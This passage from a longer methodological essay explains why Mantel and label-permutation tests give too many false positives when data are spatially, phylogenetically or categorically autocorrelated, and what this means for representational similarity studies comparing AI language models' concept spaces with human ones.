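### Testing unrelated maps

Guillot and Rousset measured how often the test goes wrong when neither variable is exchangeable. They simulated pairs of random fields, which are surfaces with a random value at every point, like a map of elevation. The two fields in a pair were independent of each other. Within each field, the covariance between the values at two points s and s′ fell exponentially with distance:

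Cov[x(s), x(s′)] = exp(−|s − s′| / κ)

Each value has a variance of 1, so the covariance between two values is also their correlation. The parameter κ determines how quickly the correlation falls with distance. The region was one unit wide, and κ was 0, 0.3 or 0.7. With κ = 0, there is no autocorrelation. With κ = 0.3, two points have a correlation of 0.72 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.04 at a distance of 1. With κ = 0.7, the correlations at those distances are 0.87 and 0.24.

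The researchers sampled both fields at the same 50 or 200 irregularly spaced sites. They generated 200 datasets for each setting and tested each with 10,000 shuffles. Since the fields were unrelated, a test at the 5% level should have been significant for about 10 of the 200 datasets.

The test produced about the right number of small p-values when there was no autocorrelation, but far too many when there was. Under the strongest autocorrelation, the false positive rate was between 25% and 40% with 50 sites and as high as 55% with 200 sites. A rate estimated from 200 datasets has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at most, so chance can't explain results this far above 5%.

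With κ = 0.7, even points on opposite sides of the region remain correlated, which could be considered unrealistic. Guillot and Rousset therefore ran another simulation based on a study of infection with the parasitic worm *Loa loa* in Cameroon. They used the real elevations of the study's 196 locations, spread over about 500 by 500 kilometers. They then simulated infection levels that were unrelated to elevation but had the same autocorrelation that the original study had estimated.

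The value of κ was again 0.7, but now in degrees of longitude and latitude. This is about 78 kilometers, or less than a sixth of the width of the area. Autocorrelation therefore faded over a much smaller part of the region than in the earlier simulations, although the locations were more clustered. Even so, in the partial Mantel test, which is supposed to correct for geographic distance, the relationship between elevation and infection was significant in 27.5% of 200 simulations.

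### Why shuffling gives the wrong chance distribution

Nearby sites usually have similar values for both variables. Shuffling one variable breaks any link between the two, as intended, but it also breaks that variable's spatial structure, so nearby sites no longer have similar values for it.

The real fields have large hills and valleys. Because there are only a few hills, those of two unrelated fields can easily line up by chance. Shuffling a field removes its hills and leaves values that jump from one site to the next, so its correlation with the other field is nearly always close to zero. The test compares a correlation between two smooth fields with correlations between a smooth field and a rough one, so its chance distribution is too narrow.

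Guillot and Rousset give an example from genetics. If a species shows isolation by distance, the shuffled data look more like data from a species whose populations exchange migrants equally at any distance. A significant result may then mean only that the real populations don't exchange migrants equally, which the biologist probably knew already.

More data can make this worse. An ordinary correlation between two variables is the simplest example. Suppose the region contains only about ten patches that vary independently. Two unrelated fields then behave much like two lists of ten unrelated numbers, however many sites the researcher samples within each patch. The correlation between two lists of n unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten.

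Shuffling treats 50 sites as 50 independent values, so the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.14. Any correlation above about 0.24 is significant at the 5% level, but the correlation between two unrelated fields exceeds this about a quarter of the time. With 200 sites, the standard deviation of the shuffled correlations falls to 0.07 and the threshold to 0.12. Correlations between unrelated fields still have a standard deviation of 0.33, because there are still only ten patches, so more than a third of unrelated pairs now look significant.

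However, Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially-constrained permutation procedure*, found that false positives became less common as the number of sites increased from 100 to 400. The results probably differ because the two studies modeled autocorrelation differently. Guillot and Rousset fixed the distance over which values are similar, so extra sites fell into the same patches of similar values. Crabot and colleagues made each site's value depend on those of its neighbors. Packing in more sites brings neighbors closer together, so each patch covers less of the region and more patches fit. Extra sites therefore help if they add new patches, but can do harm if they only add detail to existing ones.

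An average correlation near zero doesn't rule out the problem. In the settings where the partial test did worst with 50 sites, the average partial correlation was only 0.005 because large positive and negative correlations canceled out, but the positive ones still produced false positives. In the simple Mantel test, however, Crabot and colleagues found that the average rose above zero as autocorrelation increased, because pairs of nearby sites have small distances in both matrices.

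### Why the partial Mantel test doesn't repair it

Biologists have known for a long time that geography can create misleading correlations. In 1986 Peter Smouse and colleagues proposed the partial Mantel test, which adds a third matrix, Dˢ, usually containing geographic distances. The researcher uses linear regression to predict each of the other matrices from Dˢ, and then correlates what is left over. The result is the partial correlation:

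r(xy·s) = (r(xy) − r(xs) r(ys)) / √((1 − r(xs)²)(1 − r(ys)²))

Here r(xy) is the ordinary correlation between Dˣ and Dʸ, and the other two terms are their correlations with geographic distance. If r(xy) is 0.30 and both of the others are 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.05/0.75, or 0.07, so most of the apparent relationship disappears. The shuffling then works as before.

Guillot and Rousset found that the partial Mantel test kept the correct false positive rate when each variable had a linear trend across the region but no autocorrelation. With autocorrelation, it still produced far too many false positives, and four published shuffling methods gave practically identical results.

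The regression fails because geographic distance measures how far apart two sites are, but not where they are. Suppose the north of the region has a hill. Sites on the hill differ a lot in height from nearby sites at its foot and very little from each other. A straight line relating differences in height to geographic distance can't describe this pattern, so most of the hill remains in the leftover values. If the other variable happens to peak in the same place, the two sets of leftover values will be correlated. The shuffled data contain no hills, so this coincidence will again seem much rarer than it is.

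Legendre and colleagues confirmed in their own simulations that regressing on a matrix of geographic distances did not remove the spatial structure from the data. The residuals were still spatially structured.

### The dispute

Neal Oden and Robert Sokal had reported problems with the partial test in 1992, well before these simulations. In *Are partial Mantel tests adequate?*, Raufaste and Rousset (2001) gave an example in which the test's p-value didn't indicate the real false positive rate. The example was the abundance of a species in a row of places, each receiving migrants from its neighbors. Other researchers defended the test, and Rousset replied in 2002.

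In 2010 Pierre Legendre and Marie-Josée Fortin reviewed the evidence and largely supported the validity of the partial Mantel test. They wrote that Mantel tests have correct false positive rates but are often worse than other methods at detecting real relationships. They recommended using Mantel tests only for hypotheses that must be stated in terms of distances.

The claim of correct rates relied on simulations from a 2005 study by Legendre and colleagues. In their reply, Guillot and Rousset concluded that the data in that study either had no spatial autocorrelation or had it only over distances much smaller than the region, in which case shuffling would do little harm. They also thought the recommendation about distances was too vague for anyone to judge when the test is valid. Even Legendre and Fortin had simulated values at individual places and calculated the distances from them, so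 their hypotheses weren't only about distances.

Landscape geneticists offered a more practical defense of Mantel tests. Cushman and Landguth (2010), in *Spurious correlations and inference in landscape genetics*, simulated how genes spread through a population and checked whether the tests could identify which landscape features had slowed that spread. They agreed that simple correlations were misleading, but considered a series of partial Mantel tests, which they called causal modeling, "extremely effective" at identifying the true cause and rejecting wrong ones.

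Guillot and Rousset objected that this study reported average correlations rather than false positive rates. The average correlation can be near zero even when the false positive rate is very high. All of the study's simulations also used a single landscape, based on research on black bears in northern Idaho.

The critics were largely right about causal modeling. In *Re-Evaluating Causal Modeling with Mantel Tests in Landscape Genetics* (Cushman, Wasserman and colleagues, 2013), Cushman, Landguth and two others ran a broader test with 37 models of what slows gene flow. They simulated 1,248 animals for 500 generations, ten times for each model. The partial Mantel tests rarely missed the true model but often supported wrong ones too, especially when a wrong model's distances were highly correlated with the true model's.

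Zeller, Creech and colleagues (2016), in *Using simulations to evaluate Mantel‐based methods for assessing landscape resistance*, found that causal modeling identified the true model from sets of five candidates only 22% of the time. Choosing the candidate with the highest simple correlation, or with the strongest relative support in the partial tests, raised this to about 50%. Some of the errors arose because the rival models were deliberately similar, not because of autocorrelation. But they still show that a significant partial correlation is weak evidence for one explanation over another.

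Legendre and Fortin also moved closer to the critics, at least about spatial data. In their 2015 paper with Daniel Borcard, they called it incorrect to use the Mantel test to detect spatial structure or to control for it. Unlike Guillot and Rousset, they mostly emphasized the test's null hypothesis and its low power, which makes it likely to miss real relationships. In their simulations, it always had less power than a method that works with the original data and a set of spatial patterns. The Molecular Ecologist's *Should we use Mantel tests in molecular ecology?* summarized the message for biologists as "No. Stop." It added that the test is valid for true dissimilarity data, which it considers rare in ecology and evolution.

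However, Diniz Filho, Soares and colleagues (2013) argue in *Mantel test in population genetics* that careful use of the Mantel test can overcome some of its statistical problems, particularly with Mantel correlograms, which apply the test separately to different ranges of geographic distance. Borcard and Legendre (2012) found in *Is the Mantel correlogram powerful enough to be useful in ecological analysis?* that correlograms had correct false positive rates for a single response variable. This doesn't conflict with the simulations of two random fields, because a correlogram tests whether one variable has spatial structure, not whether two structured variables are related.

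### When the test is valid

The Mantel test is valid for isolation by distance if the genetic data are stationary, meaning that their statistical behavior is the same throughout the region. The locations are fixed, and the null hypothesis is that the genetic data have no spatial structure. If that hypothesis is true, the genetic values are exchangeable, so shuffling them gives a valid null distribution.

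Guillot and Rousset conclude that the simple Mantel test of a relationship between two variables is valid if both are stationary and at least one has no autocorrelation. They doubt that many studies in evolutionary biology meet this condition.

Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods*, studied this in more detail by varying the autocorrelation of the two variables separately. They used the same kind of random field as Guillot and Rousset, with κ between 0 and 1. When only one variable was autocorrelated, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. When κ exceeded about 0.2 for both, the rate was significantly too high. With 50 sites, it reached about 40% for the simple test, about 30% for the partial test, and about 55% for a related method that predicts one distance matrix from several others.

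They found the same pattern with simulated genes. They simulated two unrelated bird species, each with 12 populations in a row, and let them evolve for 100 generations. In some simulations, birds could migrate between neighboring populations, which makes neighbors genetically similar. The Mantel test falsely linked the genetic distances of the two species too often when both species could migrate, but not when only one could or when neither could.

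Quilodrán and colleagues disagree with the harsher critics about the Mantel test's power. With 50 objects and a correlation of 0.5 between two variables, the correlation between their distance matrices averaged only 0.16, but the test detected the relationship 81% of the time. When the variables had a correlation of −0.5, the distance correlation was still positive, at 0.15, because objects that differ a lot on one variable still tend to differ a lot on the other. When they imposed a correlation of 0.5 directly on the distances, the measured correlation averaged 0.48 and the test detected the relationship every time.

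This comparison somewhat favors the test, because fifty objects provide 50 pairs of values in one case and 1,225 in the other, so there was much more information to detect. But it still supports their point that low power comes from turning ordinary variables into distances, and that a hypothesis about cost distances, for example, doesn't have this problem. High power doesn't reduce false positives, though, and Quilodrán and colleagues recommend the test without a correction only when at least one side of the comparison is free of autocorrelation.

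### Species that share ancestors

Shared ancestry also causes autocorrelation, because related species inherit many of the same traits. Guillot and Rousset note that this causes the same problem as spatial autocorrelation.

If two unrelated traits both have the value 0 in ten species of bats and 1 in ten species of whales, their distance matrices are identical. The chance that a random shuffle of the species keeps the two groups intact is about 1 in 92,000, so the Mantel test will give an extremely significant result. But each trait may have changed only once, when the two lineages separated, in which case the 20 species provide about as much evidence as a single coincidence.

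Harmon and Glor (2010), in *Poor statistical performance of the Mantel test in phylogenetic comparative analyses*, examined how well the test detects whether related species resemble each other and whether two traits evolved together. Harmon (2011) later summarized the result in a message to other researchers, saying that Mantel tests have low power, need a correction for species that evolved on a tree, and are probably useful only for data that exist solely as differences. Hardy and Pavoine (2012) replied to the criticism about power in tests of whether related species resemble each other. Their new simulations showed that power depends on how the researcher measures the distances between traits and between species.

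### Shuffling that keeps the spatial structure

An obvious fix is to shuffle the data in a way that breaks the link between the variables but preserves the spatial pattern within each one. If the sites form a regular grid, the researcher can use a shift permutation, which slides all the values of one variable sideways or up and down together. Values that slide off one edge can re-enter at the opposite edge, so neighbors stay neighbors except where those edges meet. But field biologists rarely sample on a regular grid, and Guillot and Rousset mention this method without measuring how well it works.

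Crabot and colleagues tested an alternative for irregular sites, called Moran spectral randomization. It works as follows:

1. Draw up a table of weights that shows which sites are neighbors, and how strongly they are connected.
2. Use the table to calculate a set of spatial patterns, v₁, v₂ and so on. These are the eigenvectors of the table after centering its rows and columns. Some vary slowly across the whole region, while others change from one site to the next.
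3. Write the variable as a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its correlation with the variable.
4. Create an artificial variable by randomly changing the signs of these correlations while keeping their sizes.
5. Calculate a new distance matrix from the artificial variable and correlate it with the other matrix. Repeat this many times to get the chance distribution.

The method takes its name from Moran's index, a common measure of autocorrelation. For a variable x, the index is

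I(x) = Σ λᵢ cor(vᵢ, x)²

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of pattern i. The correlations are squared, so changing their signs has no effect on the index. The artificial variable has the same amount of structure as the real one at every scale, but its hills are in different places. (If the researcher has only a distance matrix, a standard method called principal coordinates analysis first turns it into variables.)

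Crabot and colleagues tried this on simulated data. They ran 1,000 simulations for each scenario, usually with 225 sites and five variables in each dataset. The simple and partial Mantel tests both gave too many false positives, and the problem grew with the number of variables. The new method brought the false positive rate back to about 5% in all scenarios and detected real relationships about as well as the ordinary tests.

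This success depends on using the right table of neighbors. In the main simulations, the researchers used the same table to generate the data and to analyze them. When they used a wrong table for the analysis, the false positive rate was 11.5%. An automatic procedure for choosing among five tables lowered it to 4.9%, but the correct table was always one of the five, which may not be true in a real study.

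Moran spectral randomization also works only with continuous variables and with distances that can be represented in ordinary Euclidean space. In Raufaste and Rousset's example, a fully valid test would have to hold four quantities constant, and the method holds only three. Crabot and colleagues consider their results good evidence that this matters little in practice.

### Changing the model or the threshold

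Another approach is to stop using distances and model the autocorrelation directly. A mixed model can predict one variable from another while allowing nearby sites to have similar errors. Guillot and Rousset expected this to give valid tests, at least with large samples, because such a model correctly describes data from random fields. They didn't measure how well the approach performed, and little software for it existed at the time.

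François Rousset and Jean-Baptiste Ferdy published a way to fit such mixed models in 2014. But mixed models need the original values, or values reconstructed from the distances, and like Moran spectral randomization, they can be sensitive to errors in how the spatial structure is described. Statisticians have developed versions of the t-test for correlations between two variables that account for autocorrelation, but these need further work before they can handle distances that don't come from values at individual sites.

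For data that exist only as distances, Quilodrán and colleagues suggest keeping the Mantel test but using a stricter significance threshold. The researcher estimates the autocorrelation, looks up the false positive rate that simulations gave for that level, and divides the usual 5% threshold by the ratio of that rate to 5%. At the maximum rate of 40%, which is eight times 5%, the new threshold would be 0.6%.

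This correction may not be strict enough, although they describe it as conservative. In the example with ten patches and 50 sites, the false positive rate was about 25%, or five times too high, so the new threshold would be 1%, which requires a correlation above 0.33. But 0.33 is only one standard deviation of the true chance distribution, so unrelated fields would still exceed it around 16% of the time. The correction does so little because a chance distribution that is too narrow is most misleading in its tails. It would be safer to simulate unrelated data with the estimated autocorrelation and set the threshold at the correlation that only 5% of the simulations exceed.

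## Why related concepts undermine the usual significance test

The label permutation test in RSA is the same as the Mantel test. In both, the researcher shuffles the items in one distance matrix and recalculates its correlation with the other. Many concepts resemble each other the way nearby sites do, so RSA should have the problem that ecologists found. For example, a robin and a sparrow are both small and have feathers, wings and a beak, so anyone who knows a robin's features can predict most of a sparrow's.

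### One test, two literatures

Some neuroscientists call this the Mantel test, as ecologists do. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* compares brain areas by the distances between their responses to different images, and reports a Mantel test with 1,000 shuffles. In *Trait-relevant movies amplify neuroticism-associated brain responses*, Popp, Weiß and colleagues (2026) used the test to check whether people with similar neuroticism scores also have similar brain activity while watching movies. They treated the participants as the items and shuffled their labels 10,000 times.

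Shuffling can mislead if participants resemble each other, and some of the participants were relatives. Popp and colleagues therefore split them into two groups of unrelated people and analyzed each group separately. Researchers who study concepts can't easily do the same, because nearly every concept is closely related to others.

Nili and colleagues describe the label permutation test in their toolbox as "definitely valid". Its null hypothesis is that the two matrices are unrelated and that the labels are therefore exchangeable. But labels can fail to be exchangeable even when the matrices are unrelated, if both systems give similar values to related items. The toolbox requires at least 20 items for this test, but that minimum doesn't fix the problem if the items come in families. In their example with real brain data, they used the test on the 92 images of faces, bodies and objects, which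 form a clear hierarchy.

The practice continues in current research. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons in monkey visual cortex, describing each by the images that activate it most, and checked whether neurons with similar activity also had similar images and similar written descriptions. For 205 neurons in one visual area, correlations between these descriptions and the neural activity were far higher than in 10,000 shuffles, where 95% of the correlations were below about 0.02.

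The matrices also had visible blocks of neurons with similar preferences. A chance threshold of 0.02 treats all 205 neurons as exchangeable, so it is probably too low. This hardly affects whether a relationship exists, since the correlation between neural activity and the images was 0.52, and both came from the same pictures. But it matters to anyone who reads the tiny p-value as evidence of 205 separate agreements.

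Ecologists and evolutionary biologists have demonstrated the problem for places and species. We infer that it also applies to concepts because the procedure is the same, and simple arithmetic can show how it would work.

### Twenty concepts and one coincidence

A set of concepts might contain ten brown animals, such as a deer and an otter, and ten red vehicles, such as a fire engine and a tractor. One system encodes only whether a thing is alive, and the other encodes only its color. In both systems, the distance is 0 between items in the same group and 1 between items in different groups, so their distance matrices are identical and the correlation between them is 1.

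Only one of the 92,378 ways to divide 20 items into two groups of ten reproduces the original division, so the p-value is about 0.00001. This low value results from a single coincidence, which is that the animals in this set are brown and the vehicles are red.

A larger set of the same kind makes the p-value even more misleading. With 50 brown animals and 50 red vehicles, it falls to about 1 in 5 × 10²⁸, although there is still only one coincidence. Adding one brown van would be more informative than adding 80 deer and fire engines, because the two systems would group it differently.

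The result depends on what the researcher shuffles:

| What the researcher shuffles | Possible orders | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 concepts | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1/92,378 |
| Concepts within each group | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| The two groups as wholes | 2 | 1 |

Shuffling concepts within their group or swapping the two groups leaves both matrices unchanged. Each of these shuffles gives a correlation of 1, so the real correlation is no higher than chance would produce.

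Two groups are an extreme case, but the problem remains with five. Suppose a researcher picks five categories at random from a very long list and takes four concepts from each. The model encodes one yes-or-no feature and people encode another. All four concepts in a category have the same value on each feature. Across the full list, the two features are unrelated, as if set by separate coin tosses for each category.

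A feature that varies across five categories can divide them into two sets in 15 ways. This gives 225 equally likely combinations for the two features. The label permutation test is significant at the 5% level in 85 of them, so its false positive rate is 38%.

The features don't have to match exactly for this to happen. If one feature separates the birds from everything else and the other separates the birds and fish from everything else, the correlation is only 0.35, but the p-value is 0.014. The test treats the 20 concepts as independent, but the researcher made only five independent choices.

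### False positives and misreadings

A significant result can mislead in two ways. It can be a false positive, as in the example with five categories, where the two features are unrelated and only seem related because each follows the same taxonomy. A researcher can also misread a correct result, in which the distances really are related, by drawing a conclusion about details when a shared category would explain the relationship just as well.

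False positives are a particular risk when a researcher tests for a specific property. Suppose the researcher uses small animals and large vehicles to test whether a model encodes size. A model that encodes only whether things are alive will produce a highly significant correlation with a matrix of size differences.

Misreadings are probably more common in comparisons between models and people. Language models learn from text by people who distinguish animals from vehicles, so the models distinguish them too. The null hypothesis that the two sets of distances are unrelated is therefore false, and a valid test should reject it. But rejecting it doesn't show that the model and the people agree on how similar robins are to sparrows, or joy to delight.

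Schütt and colleagues make a similar point about models of the brain. They consider beating chance "a low bar" because physically very similar items tend to be similar in any representation, so even very different representations usually have positively correlated distances. They warn against treating such a result as support for a particular model, a mistake they call the single-model-significance fallacy. They expanded this discussion after a reviewer observed that testing against chance is probably a more common use of RSA than comparing models.

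How the researcher chooses concepts determines which mistakes are possible. If the researcher draws each concept independently from a long list, the labels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis that the two systems' features are unrelated across that list. The test then has the correct false positive rate, even if the list contains many related concepts, such as birds. False positives become too frequent when the researcher chooses a few categories first and then picks concepts from each, or wants to draw conclusions about categories that weren't on the list. Random sampling doesn't prevent researchers from misreading a result, since a shared category can produce a real correlation in any sample.

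### How concepts differ from places

The comparison with geography works best for the number of independent observations. Sampling more sites within the same few patches adds little information about whether two maps are related, and adding more birds to a set that already has many is similarly uninformative. The comparison with species is even closer for animals, because robins and sparrows both inherited feathers from a common ancestor, and evolutionary biologists worry about this kind of autocorrelation.

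But meanings have no agreed map like the one that lets researchers measure the distance between two sites without knowing anything about their soil or climate. A whale is close to cows on a map based on ancestry, but close to sharks on one based on habitat. People's similarity judgments or a language model's vectors could provide a map, but these are often what the researcher wants to compare. Using either one to correct for relatedness could remove the agreement the researcher is trying to measure.

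Properties also differ in how closely they follow a given map. All birds and mammals have lungs, but their colors vary a lot even among close relatives. This matters because the Mantel test keeps its 5% false positive rate as long as one of the two variables is exchangeable. If a model's distances depended only on the number of letters in each word, the taxonomy would probably cause few false positives, however closely people's judgments followed it.

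The false positive rates that ecologists measured therefore don't apply to concepts. The rate for a particular study depends on how the researcher chose the items and how strongly both systems follow the same categories. The 38% in the five-category example is exact for coin tosses but doesn't estimate the rate in real studies.

### Shuffling within groups or shuffling whole groups

Gröger and colleagues use shuffling to correct for network size. They write that grouped or clustered samples need restricted permutations, shuffles that preserve the dependence among the items. The two simplest restrictions test different hypotheses.

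Shuffling only within groups tests whether two systems agree about anything beyond the groups. In the earlier example of ten animals and ten vehicles, the two systems agreed only that the categories were far apart, and their expected Spearman correlation was 0.75. That is far above the correlations produced by an unrestricted shuffle, which destroys the division between animals and vehicles. But a shuffle within groups preserves the division, so the shuffled correlations also average about 0.75 and the real one doesn't stand out. For the result to be significant, the systems would have to agree about finer distinctions, such as whether a dog is closer to a wolf than to a goldfish.

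Shuffling concepts only within groups, such as animals, guards against two systems passing the test just because both separate those groups. But if the animals include birds and mammals, the systems can still pass just by separating those. The researcher can use smaller groups, but then fewer shuffles are possible. Twenty concepts in ten pairs allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, orders, and if every concept is its own group, only the original order is possible.

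Shuffling whole groups tests whether the groups are arranged the same way in both systems, for example whether birds are closer to fish than to tools in both. If the groups differ in size, the researcher can first average the distances between each pair of groups and then shuffle this smaller matrix. Having few groups limits the strength of the evidence. Three groups can be ordered in only 6 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. The minimum is 1/24 (about 0.04) with four groups and 1/120 (about 0.008) with five, so a study needs at least four groups to reach the 5% level.

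Even these minimums can be reached only when no other order fits equally well. In the example with two yes-or-no features and five categories, several orders always tie for the best fit, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10. Shuffling whole categories would therefore prevent all 85 false positives, but it would also miss any real relationship.

Groups can also be related to each other. The 92 images fall into six categories, which can be ordered in 720 ways. But human faces resemble animal faces, and all the bodies and faces belong to living things, so the categories are not exchangeable, just as the individual images are not.

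Researchers already use shuffles of this general kind when the same people or materials appear repeatedly in their data. *Perceived community alignment increases information sharing* (2023) reports a modified Mantel test for brain scans of people who watched a series of videos. In each of 5,000 rounds, the researchers shuffled the participant labels and then the video labels, leaving the brain data in place. The results were similar to the main analysis, but fewer brain regions were significant.

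### Simulating features on a taxonomy

A researcher can generate artificial systems whose features follow the taxonomy but have no connection with the other system, instead of shuffling the real data. One way is to start with the same value for every concept and add a random change at each branch of the taxonomy. A robin's value is then the starting value plus the changes for "animal", "bird" and "robin". A sparrow shares the first two changes, a dog shares only the one for "animal", and a truck shares none. If all the changes are independent and have the same variance, the correlation between values is 2/3 for robin and sparrow, 1/3 for robin and dog, and 0 for robin and truck.

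Repeating this for many features produces an artificial system with its own distance matrix. The researcher correlates that matrix with people's distances, repeats the process 1,000 times, and checks whether the real correlation is higher than 95% of the simulated ones. This threshold accounts for whole categories lining up by chance. In the example with five categories, two unrelated yes-or-no features produce identical matrices in 15 of the 225 combinations (6.7%), so even a correlation of 1 isn't significant at the 5% level.

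When concepts fall into categories, the expected correlation between two systems' distances can rise with the number of features. Suppose again that there are five categories of four concepts, but each feature is now the sum of two random values with equal variance, one shared by the whole category and one specific to the concept. If two systems have no features in common, the expected correlation between their squared Euclidean distances is roughly 0.2 with ten features each, 0.7 with 100, and 0.95 with 1,000.

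The correlation grows because the random variation in individual features averages out, leaving the taxonomy in both matrices. The distances are then related, so a significant result is correct. But even a correlation of 0.95 would not be evidence that the systems share any features.

Simulations like these need a taxonomy and an estimate of how closely features follow it. If either is wrong, the threshold will be wrong too, just as the spatial methods gave too many false positives when ecologists used the wrong table of neighbors. A careful researcher would try several plausible taxonomies and report whether the result holds under all of them.

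Brain mapping provides a precedent for tests that preserve structure. Neighboring points on the surface of the brain tend to be similar in thickness, chemistry and connections, so two unrelated brain maps can easily look related. In *Structural Connectivity Gradients of the Temporal Lobe Serve as Multiscale Axes*, Vos de Wael, Royer and colleagues (2021) studied how connections change across the temporal lobe and whether these changes follow other properties, such as cortical thickness. They expected the similarity between neighboring points, called spatial autocorrelation, to bias ordinary tests.

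Vos de Wael and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 artificial datasets for each comparison using Moran spectral randomization, which Crabot and colleagues had tested for ecology. Other researchers can run the method with BrainSpace, a software toolbox for brain mapping.

The same method could in principle work for concepts, using a table of related concepts instead of neighboring points. But researchers would first have to agree on which concepts count as neighbors, whereas anyone can identify neighboring points on the brain's surface from a scan.

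### Resampling the items

Researchers often want to know which of two models is closer to people. Nili and colleagues point out that shuffling labels can't answer this, because it simulates models that are unrelated to people rather than models that are equally related to them. With 12 or more participants, their toolbox by default scores each model separately for each participant and tests whether one model's scores are consistently higher.

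This shows whether the result would hold for new people but not for new concepts, and so does the toolbox's default test against chance. If all 12 participants separate the brown animals from the red vehicles, all their correlations with the color system are positive, and the one-sided p-value is 1/4,096. Testing more people would lower it further without adding any concepts.

Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that predicted different distances but performed equally well on average across 1,000 items. They then simulated experiments using smaller sets drawn from these items. Tests that treated only the participants as a random sample often produced a significant difference between the models. The false positive rate grew with the number of participants and reached 60% with 40 participants.

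Adding participants makes the usual significance test more misleading. One model will usually fit the selected items slightly better by luck, and because every participant sees the same items, this advantage appears in everyone's data. More participants reduce the noise around the advantage, so it looks more reliable.

One solution is a bootstrap over items. The researcher draws a new set of the same size from the original items, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. The researcher leaves out distances between copies of the same item, because they are always zero and every model would predict them perfectly. After many repetitions, the spread of the scores estimates how much the result would vary with new items.

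Resampling people and items together requires a correction. Let σₚ² be the variance in the score that comes from the choice of people, σᵢ² the variance from the choice of items, and σₙ² the variance from measurement noise. The true variance is their sum. A bootstrap over people alone gives Vₚ = σₚ² + σₙ², and one over items alone gives Vᵢ = σᵢ² + σₙ². Resampling both at once counts the noise three times:

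V = σₚ² + σᵢ² + 3σₙ²

The correct variance is therefore 2(Vₚ + Vᵢ) − V, apart from small adjustments for the number of people and items. If the three variances are 1, 4 and 2, the true total is 7. The uncorrected bootstrap gives 11, while the correction gives 2(3 + 6) − 11 = 7.

In the simulation with 1,000 items, every test that resampled items had a false positive rate below 5%. In other simulations, which used images drawn at random from a large collection as input to a vision network, the corrected estimates were accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 items. One reviewer worried that the method was too cautious, because its false positive rate was far below 5% in simulations where the models were exactly tied on the items tested. Schütt and colleagues replied that some less cautious methods fail badly once the items vary.

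These results support resampling items when the items are a random sample from the population the researcher cares about, as they were in the simulations. They don't show that the method works for a set built from a few chosen categories. They also concern comparisons between models, so the 60% figure isn't a false positive rate for the label permutation test.

An ordinary bootstrap over items would fail for the brown animals and red vehicles. Nearly every resampled set contains both groups, and whenever it does, the correlation is exactly 1. The estimated uncertainty is therefore zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain to hold for any other concepts.

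The natural remedy is to resample whole categories, since the researcher chose the categories. But with only two, half of the resampled sets contain the same category twice, so they have no distances between categories. The researcher would have to collect data on more categories, including some brown vehicles and red animals.

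## What comparisons of models with human concept spaces have found

Many studies have compared AI models with human concept spaces, and most report substantial agreement. Some use a model's answers to questions, while others use its activations, which are the only direct evidence of its internal geometry.

### How well answers reveal activations

If a model's answers closely followed its activations, this difference wouldn't matter much. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely they do in eight language models, using 5,000 common nouns. The study compared each model only with itself, not with people.

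The models did two tasks. In forced choice, a model received a word with 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 trials per word, every other noun appeared once as a candidate. In free association, the model received a single word and listed five associated words, repeating this 126 times per word. Two words counted as similar if they led to similar answers.

The correlation between these similarities and those in the model's own activations was 0.43 for forced choice and only 0.18 for free association. Both figures are averages over all layers, so they aren't inflated by choosing the best one. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears with, scored 0.20, so a model's free associations predicted its activations about as poorly as word vectors from a different system did. The average geometry of the other seven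 models' activations scored 0.74, far higher than the model's own answers on either task.

This comparison somewhat favors the other models, because averaging over seven of them removes a lot of noise. The answers did contain information about the activations. For forced choice, 20% of each word's five nearest neighbors matched those in the activations, compared with 0.1% by chance. But when Schiekiera and colleagues predicted a model's internal similarities from word vectors and the other models, adding the model's own answers raised the explained variance only from about 57% to 59%.

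A study of a model's answers can show that the model judges similarity as people do, but the resulting score doesn't apply to its activations.

### Odd-one-out choices for 1,854 objects

The best-known positive result comes from *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, in which Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models. They used 1,854 objects, the same number as in the large human dataset from Hebart and colleagues. According to Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images.

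Du and colleagues then fitted a space with 66 dimensions to the models' choices. The dimensions were stable and people could interpret them; one related to animals, for example, and another to fine-grained patterns. Objects formed clusters by meaning, much as they do in the human space. The models' spaces also matched activity in brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies and scenes. Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, made choices more consistent with people's.

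This is good evidence that the models' answers have a humanlike geometry, because the object set is large and varied and the models did the same kind of task as people. The nameable dimensions are also more informative than a single correlation would be. But a dimension's name usually comes from the objects that score highest on it, so two dimensions can both deserve the name "animal" and still give many other objects different scores. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are "not identical" to human ones, though they share fundamental similarities.

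It is also unclear how much of this agreement requires a large language model. Studdiford and colleagues rotated and rescaled the spaces of 77 models to fit the human space as closely as possible, then measured how much of the human variance each explained. FastText did notably well, although it is far smaller than any of the language models. Simple statistics about which words occur together apparently capture much of the human arrangement of common objects.

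Agreement doesn't simply increase with ability, either. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models with much weaker benchmark results. Across the 77 models, the best predictor of agreement was instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that this training makes models' representations more humanlike. But a model without instruction tuning may have the same arrangement of concepts and score lower because it gives random or confused answers. Comparing activations before and after the tuning would help to separate these explanations.

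### Similar choices from different dimensions

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* compared individual dimensions as well as overall similarity. The researchers simulated odd-one-out choices using activations from a late layer of VGG-16, a network Dujmović and colleagues had also used in their pixel studies. They then fitted dimensions to these choices with the method they used for people's choices, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The RSA correlation between the two spaces was a moderate 0.55.

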